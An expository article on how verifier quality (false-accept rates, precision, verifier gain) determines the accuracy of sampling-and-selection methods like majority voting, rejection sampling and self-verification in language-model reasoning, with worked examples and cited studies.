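# How the quality of verification determines reasoning accuracy when a model selects among its own solutions

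## Sampling, checking and selecting: the parts of the procedure

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, and people use such models to solve problems in mathematics, programming and science. Asking the model once and accepting its answer takes the least computation. A procedure that uses more computation has the model attempt the same problem many times, checks the attempts, and then either returns one of them or has the model read some of them and try again. Researchers call this test-time scaling because the extra computation happens when the model answers a question, not during training. It often raises accuracy substantially, but it can also lower it. Which happens depends mostly on how often a wrong attempt passes the check and what the procedure then does with it.

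### One problem, four attempts

A jacket costs 80 euros. The shop cuts the price by 25%, then raises the new price by 25%. What does the jacket cost now? Suppose a model attempts this four times:

- A quarter of 80 is 20, so the price falls to 60. A quarter of 60 is 15, so it rises to 75. Answer: 75.
- A cut of 25% and a rise of 25% cancel out. Answer: 80.
- A quarter of 80 is 20. The price falls by 20 and then rises by 20. Answer: 80.
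- The price falls to 60. A quarter of 60 is 12, so it rises to 72. Answer: 72.

Only 75 is correct. Each of the four attempts is a *candidate*, which is a complete solution ending in an answer. The chance that a single candidate is correct is the model's *single-attempt accuracy*, $p$. If one in four attempts at the jacket problem is typically correct, $p$ is 0.25 for that problem.

The same model gives different answers to the same problem because each token (a word or part of a word) is drawn at random. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. If one attempt draws "cancel" early on where another drew "60", the rest of the two solutions will differ. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are drawn. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, but answers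 from models on shared servers still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to server load. The number of requests a server handles together changes the order in which its chips add numbers, and because computer arithmetic rounds, a different order can give a slightly different sum. Variation between answers is useful for generating candidates, because four copies of "they cancel out" would give the model no more to choose from than one.

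### Ways to pick an answer

The simplest rule is *majority voting*, which returns the most common answer among the candidates. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) calls this self-consistency. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on the final answer more often than wrong ones do. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting fails on the jacket problem because two different mistakes happen to give 80, which gets the most votes.

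Other selection rules need a *verifier*, which is anything that judges a candidate. *Trust but Verify!* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) surveys the kinds in use. Some verifiers are fixed rules, which take little compute but can fail to match equivalent answers such as "2 hours" and "120 minutes". Some are models that output a score, and others are models that write a critique before giving a verdict. Proof checkers and tests for computer programs can also serve as verifiers. A verifier may check only the final answer or each step of the solution. In *self-verification*, the model that wrote the candidates also judges them.

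With a verifier that accepts or rejects candidates, a procedure can use *rejection sampling*, which draws candidates until the verifier accepts one and returns that one. With a verifier that outputs a score, it can use *best-of-N*, which draws $N$ candidates and returns the one with the highest score. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out an advantage over voting, which is that a strong verifier can find a correct answer that few candidates give. But suppose the verifier catches "they cancel out" and the slip in 60 ÷ 4 but misses the error in the solution that adds the 20 euros back. Rejection sampling then returns 75 or 80, whichever comes up first. Best-of-N returns 80 if that solution scores 0.9 and the correct one scores 0.8.

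### Two conditions for success

Any procedure that ends by returning one of its candidates must meet two conditions. There has to be a correct candidate, and the procedure has to choose it. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes this as a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{a correct candidate exists}) \times P(\text{it is selected} \mid \text{it exists})$$

*Coverage* is the probability that at least one of $N$ candidates is correct. It equals the accuracy of a *perfect selector*, a hypothetical selector that picks a correct candidate whenever there is one, so no real selector can be more accurate on the same candidates.

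If attempts at a single problem are independent and each is correct with probability $p$, all $N$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so coverage is $1-(1-p)^N$. For $p = 0.3$ and $N = 10$, the chance of ten failures is $0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$, so coverage is about 97%.

Coverage after repeated attempts depends on how a model's accuracy varies across problems, as well as on its average accuracy. If a model solves every problem 30% of the time, ten attempts will cover 97% of the benchmark. If it solves half the problems 60% of the time and never solves the other half, its average is still 30%, but ten attempts cover almost exactly 50%. Any spread in difficulty lowers coverage in this way because $1-(1-p)^N$ is concave in $p$ (each further bit of accuracy adds less coverage than the bit before), so its average over problems is never higher than its value at the average $p$.

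The error is large on real data. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model Meta released in 2024, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. From that average, the simple formula predicts 96% coverage at ten attempts. Using each problem's measured solve rate instead gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out what this does to the growth of coverage. On any one problem, each further attempt multiplies the chance of total failure by the same factor, $1-p$, so failure dies away exponentially. The average over problems behaves differently. If $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of total failure is

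$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N \, dp = \frac{1}{N+1},$$

which is still 9% after ten attempts, where a single problem with $p = 0.5$ would be down to 0.1%. More generally, if the density of problems near $p = 0$ behaves like $p^{\,b-1}$, the uncovered share falls like $N^{-b}$. A small number of very hard problems therefore sets the pace at large $N$, and an average accuracy reveals nothing about how many of them there are. Estimating coverage takes solve rates problem by problem.

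### Coverage without selection

The experiment that made the gap between coverage and selection widely known is now mostly of historical interest as far as the models go. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 independent candidates per problem on several benchmarks of mathematics and programming. To estimate coverage at a smaller number $k$, they counted the correct candidates $C$ among the $N$ they had drawn and computed the share of all groups of $k$ that contain at least one:

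$$1 - \binom{N-C}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

One of the four candidates for the jacket problem is correct. Three of the six possible pairs contain it, so the estimate for two attempts is 50%.

On Brown and colleagues' 128 MATH problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 candidates to 98.44% with 10,000. They tried selecting answers by majority voting, by best-of-N with a reward model (a separate model that scores answers), and by a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same increase in candidates, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. In Iyengar's reanalysis of the released samples, majority voting stays near 43% while coverage reaches 98%. Majority voting is still well above the 27% accuracy of a single attempt, but most of that gain comes with relatively few candidates.

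Voting stops improving because, as candidates accumulate, each answer's share of the vote approaches the probability that the model produces it, so the most probable answer wins. If half of all attempts at the jacket problem end in 80, which is wrong, and a quarter end in 75, which is correct, a vote over ten thousand attempts will almost certainly select 80. Coverage, by contrast, counts the problem as solved if any attempt ends in 75.

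Brown and colleagues checked by hand whether correct answers like these came from valid reasoning or lucky guesses, which would leave a verifier little to find. They read 105 solutions that had reached the right answer on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and judged the reasoning valid in more than 90% of them. On the problems that the model solved at most a tenth of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were valid, and three of the other four belonged to a problem whose official answer was wrong. This suggests that a better verifier would have had valid solutions to find, but GSM8K is easier than MATH, so the result doesn't settle the matter for harder problems.

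The gap closes when a program can check candidates automatically. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, and the whole increase in coverage counted as success. But selection was perfect by construction, because the tests used to choose a candidate also defined whether an issue was solved. Programmers rarely have such tests for a new bug.

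The gap between voting and coverage is smaller for newer models on some benchmarks, but not all. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, drew eight candidates per problem. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-1.7B scored 45.9% by voting with a coverage of 61.4%, and the larger Qwen3-8B scored 78.7% with a coverage of 83.5%. On the 2024 Harvard-MIT tournament, however, Qwen3-8B scored 44.6% by voting with a coverage of 61.7%. These gaps come from eight candidates, so they aren't directly comparable with gaps at 10,000 candidates.

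Selection is not always the main source of error. *TraceViT* (2026) describes a solver for the visual grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 that votes over 510 transformed versions of each puzzle and submits its top two answers. In 23.8% of tasks, none of the candidates was correct. In another 8.5%, the correct grid was among the candidates but was not submitted. A perfect verifier could have recovered only this second group.

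### When every candidate is wrong

If the model had produced only the three wrong solutions to the jacket problem, no voting rule or verifier could return 75. But a reader might get 75 by correcting the solution that ends in 72, which uses the right method but has an error in one division.

*Refinement* means writing a new solution after reading one or more earlier ones. The model's *context* is what it reads before it writes, including the problem, the instructions and any earlier attempts. A summary can replace the full text of those attempts. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which the model writes several drafts in parallel, condenses them into a summary of limited length, and then writes new attempts from only the problem and the summary. The summary notes agreements, contradictions and intermediate results. The cycle can repeat,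 and the last round produces a single solution.

Refinement occasionally produces a correct answer when every candidate is wrong, which selection cannot do. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Refine*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to refine sets of four candidates. When all four were wrong, it got the answer right 5.9% of the time. When exactly one was right, it succeeded 60.2% of the time, compared with 18.8% for voting. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) reports correct answers from all-wrong sets on about 1% of questions.

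These recoveries don't show that the wrong candidates helped, because the model gets another try at the problem and might have solved it anyway. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, tested this by adding a *fresh solve*, a new attempt from the problem alone. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was right 15.5% of the time with four wrong candidates in the context and 27.7% of the time with none. The result covers one small model on two competitions, and the two conditions differed by only about 20 problems, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain. In a constructed task where the answer was the sum of two numbers, each available only in a different wrong candidate, the same model succeeded 76.7% of the time with the candidates and never without them. So wrong candidates can contain useful information, but on ordinary competition problems they lowered this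 model's accuracy.

### How a verifier's error does harm

Suppose again that the verifier accepts the solution that takes 20 euros off the price and then adds 20 back. If the procedure returns this solution, the user gets the wrong answer, 80. How often such errors reach the user depends on the verifier's *precision*, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Checking helps only where precision exceeds the single-attempt accuracy $p$.

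If the procedure instead places that solution in the context as a promising draft, the user does not see an error yet, but the next attempt starts from a text in which the price "rises by 20". That attempt is more likely to end in 80 than one that starts from the problem alone. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave this pull toward earlier mistakes its name. Returning a wrong candidate is a failure of selection that a better final check can prevent, but when the model reads one, its later attempts become less accurate, and there may be no correct candidate for even a perfect final check to select.

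## Measuring how well a verifier separates right from wrong solutions

Measuring how many of a verifier's accepted candidates are wrong requires a set of problems with known answers. The solver, the model that writes the candidates, attempts each problem several times. A person or a program checks every candidate against the known answer, and the verifier judges the same candidates without seeing that answer.

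### Counting the four outcomes

Suppose a solver produces 1,000 candidates, of which 300 are correct, and the verdicts come out like this:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Wrong candidates | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| All candidates | 410 | 590 | 1,000 |

The *true-accept rate*, $t$, is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, here 270 out of 300, or 0.9. The *false-accept rate*, $f$, is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts, here 140 out of 700, or 0.2. Many papers call these the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Precision, calculated from the first column, is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, here 270 out of 410, or 66%.

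These measurements depend on how accurately the answers are marked right or wrong. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, compared automatic marking rules with human labels on 5,556 answers to mathematics problems. Exact text matching gave the same result as the human label for 75.9% of answers, and a rule that first removed differences in spacing and notation did so for 89.5%. Xin deliberately included many answers on which the rules gave different results, so an ordinary set of answers would probably show fewer errors.

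Even a modest marking error can badly distort $f$. If the marker counts a tenth of the correct candidates as wrong, and the verifier accepts nine in ten of those, the accepted ones look like false accepts. With the numbers in the table, $f$ would appear to be 23% instead of 20%. With 900 correct candidates and 100 wrong ones, it would appear to be 53%, because 90 of the 190 candidates marked wrong would be right. Marking therefore needs more careful checking on easier problems, where more of the candidates are correct.

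### From accept rates to precision

The precision in the table holds only for problems on which 30% of attempts succeed. For any other single-attempt accuracy $p$, it follows from $t$ and $f$. Out of all candidates, a share $tp$ is both correct and accepted, and a share $f(1-p)$ is wrong but accepted anyway. So

$$\text{precision} = \frac{tp}{tp + f(1-p)}.$$

With $t = 0.9$, $f = 0.2$ and $p = 0.3$, this gives $0.27/(0.27+0.14)$, the same 66%. On harder problems, where $p = 0.05$, the same verifier's precision falls to $0.045/(0.045+0.19)$, or 19%. The verifier is no worse at telling right from wrong, but there are now 19 wrong candidates for every correct one, so accepting a fifth of the wrong ones produces about four false accepts for each true one.

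Filtering still helps here, since 19% is better than 5%. Precision exceeds $p$ when $t > tp + f(1-p)$. Subtracting $tp$ from both sides gives $t(1-p) > f(1-p)$, which simplifies to $t > f$ when a problem has both correct and wrong candidates. For such problems, an accepted candidate is more likely to be correct than a random one if and only if the verifier accepts correct candidates more often than wrong ones. If $t = f$, the verdicts carry no information. If $t < f$, returning a rejected candidate would be better.

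How much filtering helps is easier to see in terms of odds, the ratio of correct to wrong:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{t}{f} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The example verifier multiplies the odds by 4.5 on every problem. Reaching 90% precision from $p = 0.3$ requires a multiplier of 21, so $f$ must fall to about 4% if $t$ stays at 0.9. Starting from $p = 0.05$ requires a multiplier of 171, so $f$ must fall to about 0.5%. Raising $t$ to 1, so that the verifier accepts every correct candidate, would increase the multiplier only to 5 if $f$ stayed at 0.2.

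Some real judges are much weaker than this example. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models on solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. On average, the judges accepted 93.1% of the correct solutions and 50.7% of the wrong ones. A judge's acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by only 1.8, so if half the solutions to a problem are correct, about 65% of the accepted ones are.

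A verifier that outputs a score has a different $t$ and $f$ at each acceptance threshold. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that the curve of these pairs determines the accuracy of both rejection sampling and best-of-N on each problem.

### Why accuracy is a misleading score for a verifier

A verifier's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, can be a misleading measure of how well it separates right from wrong solutions. Accuracy equals $tp + (1-f)(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of candidates that are correct, and $t$ and $f$ are the shares of correct and incorrect candidates that the verifier accepts. If 90% of candidates are correct, a verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate, even though it filters out no wrong answers. A stricter verifier with $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$ is only 81% accurate on the same candidates, yet 98.6% of those it accepts are correct. On hard problems with $p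 = 0.05$, a verifier that rejects everything is 95% accurate but leaves no answer to select.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, saw a milder version of this in real models. Larger models were more accurate verifiers and rejected fewer correct solutions, but their false-accept rates did not consistently fall with size and often rose.

One remedy is a score that does not depend on $p$. For choosing a judge to compare models, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend Youden's $J = t - f$, or equivalently balanced accuracy, $(J+1)/2$. A verifier that accepts everything has $J = 0$. If a judge estimates how often each of two models succeeds, a true difference of $\Delta$ between them appears as $J\Delta$, so a low $J$ makes real differences harder to detect. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing a judge by balanced accuracy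 found the one that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ordinary accuracy.

When the goal is to return a single answer, though, $J$ can rank the worse verifier higher. One of Collot and colleagues' examples has two judges and 1,000 items, 200 of them positive. Judge A flags 50 of the positives and 20 of the others. Judge B flags 40 positives and nothing else. $J$ is 0.225 for A and 0.2 for B, so balanced accuracy is also higher for A. But if the positives were correct solutions, rejection sampling with B would always return a correct one, while with A it would return a wrong one 29% of the time. B would need more samples, because it accepts one candidate in 25 where A accepts one in 14. $J$ and precision rank the judges differently because $J$ depends on the difference between $t$ and $f$, while precision depends on their ratio.

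### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues propose a measure built for this use. *Verifier gain* is precision minus the solver's single-attempt accuracy, and substituting the precision formula gives

$$\text{gain} = \text{precision} - p = \frac{p(1-p)(t-f)}{tp + f(1-p)}.$$

A verifier that accepts everything has zero gain at any $p$. The example verifier, with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$, has a gain of 36 percentage points at $p = 0.3$, 14 at $p = 0.05$ and 8 at $p = 0.9$. The gain shrinks at both ends because it contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is small when there are few correct candidates to select or few wrong ones to reject.

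The idea has a predecessor. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the improvement from filtering, mainly for models that verified their own solutions, and found that this gap did not rise with the model's accuracy as a solver. Lu and colleagues extended the measurement to pairs in which one model solves and another verifies. (Whether a model should check its own work is a separate decision.)

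Verifier gain predicts the result of rejection sampling without running it, using only one set of candidate solutions marked right or wrong and one verdict on each. To test the prediction, Lu and colleagues took the three smallest models from each of four families (Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models) and paired each of the 12 as a solver with each of the 12 as a verifier, for 144 pairs. Each pair used rejection sampling with up to ten attempts per problem, and if the verifier accepted none, the last attempt counted as the answer. The researchers then compared the improvement in accuracy with the predicted gain, averaging each pair's results over nine benchmarks, from grade-school word problems to Sudoku.

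The correlation between predicted and actual gains was much stronger with ten attempts than with three. This is expected, because the formula describes the case where the verifier eventually accepts a candidate, which may not happen in only a few attempts. The example verifier at $p = 0.3$ accepts 41% of candidates, so it accepts none about 21% of the time with three attempts and only 0.5% of the time with ten.

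This is good evidence that verifier gain can be used to distinguish better pairs from worse ones. It is weaker evidence about the size of the improvement, because forecasts that were double the true improvement for every pair would correlate just as well. There is reason to suspect that the forecasts are too high.

### Pooling hides the hard problems

A benchmark might have two problems, where the solver gets the first right 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, and the verifier has $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$ on both. If the solver attempts each problem equally often, half of all candidates are correct. Putting $p = 0.5$ into the formula gives a precision of 75%, which is also the share of accepted candidates that are correct when both problems are pooled.

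Rejection sampling has an accuracy of 61% on these two problems, below the 75% pooled figure. Precision is $0.81/(0.81+0.03)$, or 96%, on the first problem and $0.09/(0.09+0.27)$, or 25%, on the second. The procedure returns one answer to each problem, so its accuracy is the average of the two. The gain over a single attempt is 11 percentage points, less than half the 25 implied by the pooled figure.

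Pooled precision is higher because it counts accepted candidates, and 70% of them come from the easy problem. A user who asks about both problems gets one answer to each, regardless of how many candidates the verifier rejects.

Iyengar proves in general that if candidates for a problem are independent, the chance of returning a correct one converges to that problem's own precision as the number of candidates grows, so accuracy on a benchmark converges to the average of these precisions. When $t$ and $f$ are the same on every problem and $t > f$, pooling can overstate this average but not understate it, because precision, like coverage, is then concave in $p$.

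Lu and colleagues' formula uses values of $p$, $t$ and $f$ calculated over a whole dataset, so it can have this error. Their ranking of pairs may still hold, because all the pairs were tested on the same problems, but someone deciding whether a particular gain is worth the extra computation needs the averaged figure.

On real problems $t$ and $f$ also vary, which can add a second error. Iyengar tried to forecast how much accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, would improve if each candidate were judged by a majority vote of nine judge calls instead of a single call. A forecast that let $p$ vary between questions, but ignored how the judges' accept rates varied with it, predicted an improvement of 10.0 percentage points with 64 candidates per question. The actual improvement was 4.8 points. Both accept rates were correlated with question difficulty, with rank correlations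 of 0.54 for $t$ and 0.65 for $f$. Iyengar's forecast fell to 4.6 points when he averaged over the labelled questions, using each question's own candidates and accept rates.

The practical measure is the unweighted average of the verifier's precision on each labelled problem. Problems where the verifier accepts no solutions must stay in the average, because dropping them would make a very strict verifier look better than it is. Their score depends on what the procedure does in that case, and they count as failures if it gives no answer.

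### How many problems to label

Measuring per-problem precision requires several candidates per problem, and Iyengar's labelled sets typically had 8 to 64. But additional candidates for the same problem add less information than independent samples would, because a verifier that makes a mistake on one candidate tends to make the same mistake on the others.

Xin measured how strong this effect was for rule-based verifiers, using 24,998 groups of eight answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent answers:

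$$\frac{8}{1 + (8-1) \times 0.53} \approx 1.7$$

Suppose someone estimates $f = 0.2$ from 800 wrong candidates, eight for each of 100 problems. The 95% margin of error would be about 3 percentage points if the candidates were independent, but it is about 6 with Xin's correlation. Language-model verifiers may have a different correlation, and part of Xin's figure may reflect that some problems are harder than others. Either way, the correlation is a reason to label more problems before drawing more candidates for each.

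Treating every candidate as a separate observation makes the error bars too narrow. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), which tests AI agents, resamples whole tasks instead. Applied to a verifier, the method draws problems at random with replacement, keeps all the candidates for each one, recomputes the average precision, and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty. In that study, four runs on the same task usually agreed, and the uncertainty on a test score was about ±0.24 with 20 test tasks. Twenty problems would be too few to distinguish the example verifier's 66% precision from 50%.

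### Weakening a verifier on purpose

Comparing two real verifiers rarely shows the effect of false accepts alone, because the verifiers usually differ in $t$ as well. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) built a set of verifiers that differ almost only in $f$. They used 28 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark that Qwen3-8B solved at least once in 512 attempts but in fewer than 70% of them. They labeled each problem's 512 programs as correct or wrong using the benchmark's full test suite, which has about 40 tests per problem. They then searched for small groups of tests that would reject close to 25%, 50% or 75% of the wrong programs. These groups contained fewer than two tests on average.

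None of the tests rejects a correct program from the original 512, because a program counted as correct only if it passed the whole suite, and the researchers kept extra tests written by the model only if all the correct programs gave the same output. So $t$ is 1 on these programs. The value of $f$ is about 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, depending on the verifier. Two more verifiers complete the range, one that accepts everything ($f = 1$) and one that uses the full test suite ($f = 0$).

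Yoshiyama and colleagues list how often Qwen3-8B solves each problem, which makes it possible to calculate what the precision formula predicts for plain rejection sampling with unlimited attempts:

| Wrong programs rejected | Average of per-problem precisions | Pooled precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | 27% |
| 25% | 31% | 33% |
| 50% | 37% | 42% |
| 75% | 47% | 59% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Rejecting the first three quarters of the wrong programs adds 20 percentage points to the average, and rejecting the last quarter adds 53. A test suite that catches most wrong programs can therefore still miss most of the possible gain. The pooled column is too high by up to 12 points, even though all these problems come from one benchmark and the selection has already removed the easiest.

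In the experiment, each method submitted eight programs per problem. The verifier filtered them, and the score was the share of the remaining programs that passed the full test suite, averaged over problems. The three methods that depend on the verifier all scored lower as it became weaker. One samples programs from Qwen3-8B and filters them, one also takes a vote among programs that behave alike, and one, called ACE, revises the instructions in the prompt after seeing test results. Sampling more programs helped mainly when the verifier was strong.

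The fourth method, Test-Time Self-Play, scored highest with every verifier, and its score hardly varied with verifier strength. It trains the model on practice problems that the model writes based on the target problem. The training doesn't use the target problem's verifier. With no verifier, the training raised the score by 35 percentage points.

The clearest evidence about false accepts comes from plain sampling. The programs come from the same model at every verifier strength and the full suite always decides what is correct, so the lower scores with weaker verifiers reflect their higher $f$. With ACE, a weak verifier also gives the model misleading feedback, which changes the programs the model writes next. Self-Play's scores stayed flat, but its training changed $p$, so they don't show that false accepts are harmless. If training left the model solving most problems nearly always or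 nearly never, the factor $p(1-p)$ in the gain would be small and filtering could add little. Training achieved almost nothing on the nine problems that Qwen3-8B originally solved at most 10% of the time. Plain sampling with the strongest verifiers did slightly better on those problems, because it occasionally produced a correct program that the tests could identify.

Yoshiyama and colleagues set the rejection rates in this comparison using programs from the original model, but a trained model may make different mistakes, which the same one or two tests may catch more or less often. In Iyengar's results on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, $f$ varied widely when only the solver changed. The benchmark's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, and 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rankings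 by $f$ and by single-attempt accuracy had a correlation of 0.97. A better solver raises $p$, but its remaining mistakes can be harder to catch, so a false-accept rate measured with one solver may be far too low for a better one.

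## Deciding whether a model should check its own solutions

The solver itself is the easiest verifier to set up, because it is already running and needs only a second prompt. The alternatives are another language model or a program, such as a test suite or a proof checker. A verifier's false-accept rate varies with whose mistakes it is judging, so the choice depends on how well each option catches this particular solver's mistakes.

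### Self, same-family and cross-family checking

Lu and colleagues, who proposed verifier gain, also made the broadest comparison between models checking their own solutions and models checking those of others. They had 37 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, solve nine benchmarks and judge solutions. Each verifier received the problem and a solution, wrote out its reasoning and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". The solutions came from the verifier itself, another model in its family (a small Llama 3 model judged by a large one, for example), or a model from another family.

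The main results cover 21 models that had gone through post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant or reasoner. Self-verification produced the smallest gains and cross-family verification the largest. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and from other models in their family, but slightly fewer from models in other families.

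Part of the difference in gain arises because even an unbiased verifier gains less when most candidates are correct. A strong model that checks itself is checking a strong solver, whereas the cross-family average also includes weak solvers. The rise in false accepts is better evidence, because $f$ is measured only on wrong solutions. But a strong solver's mistakes can also be harder for any verifier to catch, as they were on HumanEval. Consistent with this, *Mind the Gap* changed one model at a time and found that the gain rose with the verifier's pre-training compute and fell with the solver's. Moving to a larger model that checks itself changes both at once.

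Some of the study's "cross-family" pairs are also closely related, because its DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 model. This probably makes the measured advantage of cross-family verification smaller than it would be between unrelated models.

Lu and colleagues also directly measured how similar the models' solutions were. For 12 of the models, they turned each solution into a vector with a text-embedding model and averaged the cosine similarity between two models' solutions to the same problems. The more similar the solutions were, the more of the solver's wrong answers the verifier accepted, both in the 24 same-family pairs and in the 108 cross-family pairs. In the cross-family pairs, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose. These are correlations, though, and two strong reasoning models may resemble each other partly because both write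 long solutions and have few easy mistakes left.

### Whether models favour their own mistakes

A cleaner test gives every verifier the same set of wrong answers. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verification Mirage*, using questions about medical images and six open-weight models that read both images and text. Each model judged wrong answers from all six in a new context, without being told which model had written them. The researchers then fitted a statistical model with separate terms for how lenient each verifier is, how convincing each solver's mistakes are, and whether the solver and verifier are the same.

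All six models accepted their own mistakes more readily than comparable mistakes by other models, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. A verifier that accepts half of other models' comparable mistakes would accept about 70% of its own at the low end of that range and about 90% at the high end. The analysis accounts for each verifier's general leniency and for how convincing the mistakes are, so neither can explain the difference. The size of the effect may be different for larger models, since these were small. It may also vary by subject, since in a separate comparison false accepts were 22 to 34 percentage points more common on medical questions than on general ones.

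Having the model solve the problem again before it looks at the candidate doesn't eliminate the bias. Jin and colleagues tried this on answers they knew to be wrong, and in 79.0% of cases the new answer repeated the old mistake or was compatible with it. The main problem is therefore that the model misreads the image the same way both times, not that it sees the earlier answer.

A check that differs from solving worked better. In MirageCheck, the model answers again without seeing its first answer, then turns any disagreement between the two answers into a narrow question about the image. A fresh call answers only that question, and another call decides which of the two answers the recorded observation supports. This lowered false accepts by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that judged without seeing the candidate. The check can also reject correct answers. An earlier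 version withdrew 12.1% of true accepts along with 23.9% of false ones. Because the check starts from a disagreement, it is also unlikely to catch a mistake that the model makes both times.

For other kinds of problem, one labelled set of the solver's candidate solutions is enough to compare the average per-problem precision of self-verification with that of each alternative verifier.

### Whether strong reasoners have already checked their work

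Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models, the strongest families that Lu and colleagues tested, gained almost nothing from self-verification. They suggest that these models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves few errors for a separate check to find. They report signs of checking in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1–2% of outputs from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

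These percentages come from a keyword search that counted any solution containing at least one listed phrase. The list includes "let me verify" and "double-check", but also "wait", "hold on" and "mistake", so a match doesn't establish that the model checked anything or caught an error. The comparison also rests on four model families that differ in accuracy and training as well as in how often they use these phrases. A direct test would stop a model from rechecking while it solves, then measure whether a separate check helps more.

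Some evidence goes against the explanation. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses which found that most such checks are "fake", meaning that they hardly affect the final answer. To test recovery from errors, Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked versions of Qwen2.5-7B to continue them. A version with extra training in solving recovered only marginally more often than the original, while a version trained to judge solutions did much better. Qwen2.5 rarely writes "wait", so this isn't a direct test of Qwen3, but it shows that a model can become a better solver without becoming much better at noticing errors.

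The repeated mistakes in Jin and colleagues' experiment suggest a simpler explanation. The errors left after long reasoning are ones the model failed to catch, and it is likely to miss them again.

Comparing models before and after post-training holds more things constant. Post-training raised average solving accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. When the models judged their own solutions afterwards, they rejected fewer correct ones but accepted more wrong ones, and their verifier gain fell. Both families, especially Qwen3, became better at verifying other families' solutions. Post-training also removed many of the easy mistakes from the models' own solutions, so their verifier gain on those solutions could have fallen even if they hadn't become worse judges.

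*Mind the Gap* appears to contradict this, since it reports that self-verification gains grow with pre-training compute. Lu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the older models in that study. The definition of a gain probably matters at least as much. The gain that grows is the *relative* gap, which is the improvement divided by the distance to perfect accuracy. If self-verification takes one model from 50% to 60% and a better one from 90% to 93%, the absolute gain falls from 10 points to 3, while the relative gain rises from 20% to 30%.

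Lu and colleagues measure the absolute gain, which shows a user how many more answers will be correct. Their results are compatible with the earlier study, which found no such trend in the absolute gain either. When its researchers kept only solutions that passed three kinds of self-check, the improvements for four Qwen2 models, from smallest to largest, were 3.1, 7.6, 5.5 and 3.7 points. The trend in the relative gap also depended on the method of checking, and all the study's main experiments used base models without post-training.

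### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

The usual argument for self-verification is that checking takes less work than solving. To check a completed Sudoku, a reader only has to look for repeated digits in rows, columns and boxes. To check an answer to 3SAT, a puzzle about choosing true or false for each of several variables, the reader only has to substitute the values and see whether every condition holds.

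Lu and colleagues found larger gains on these two tasks and on the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and AIME. Gains were smaller on general knowledge, common sense and science questions, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one, and on matrix multiplication, where the straightforward check is to redo the multiplication. On a set of trivia questions, *Mind the Gap* reported gains of less than 1 percentage point for every Qwen2 model, although the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly.

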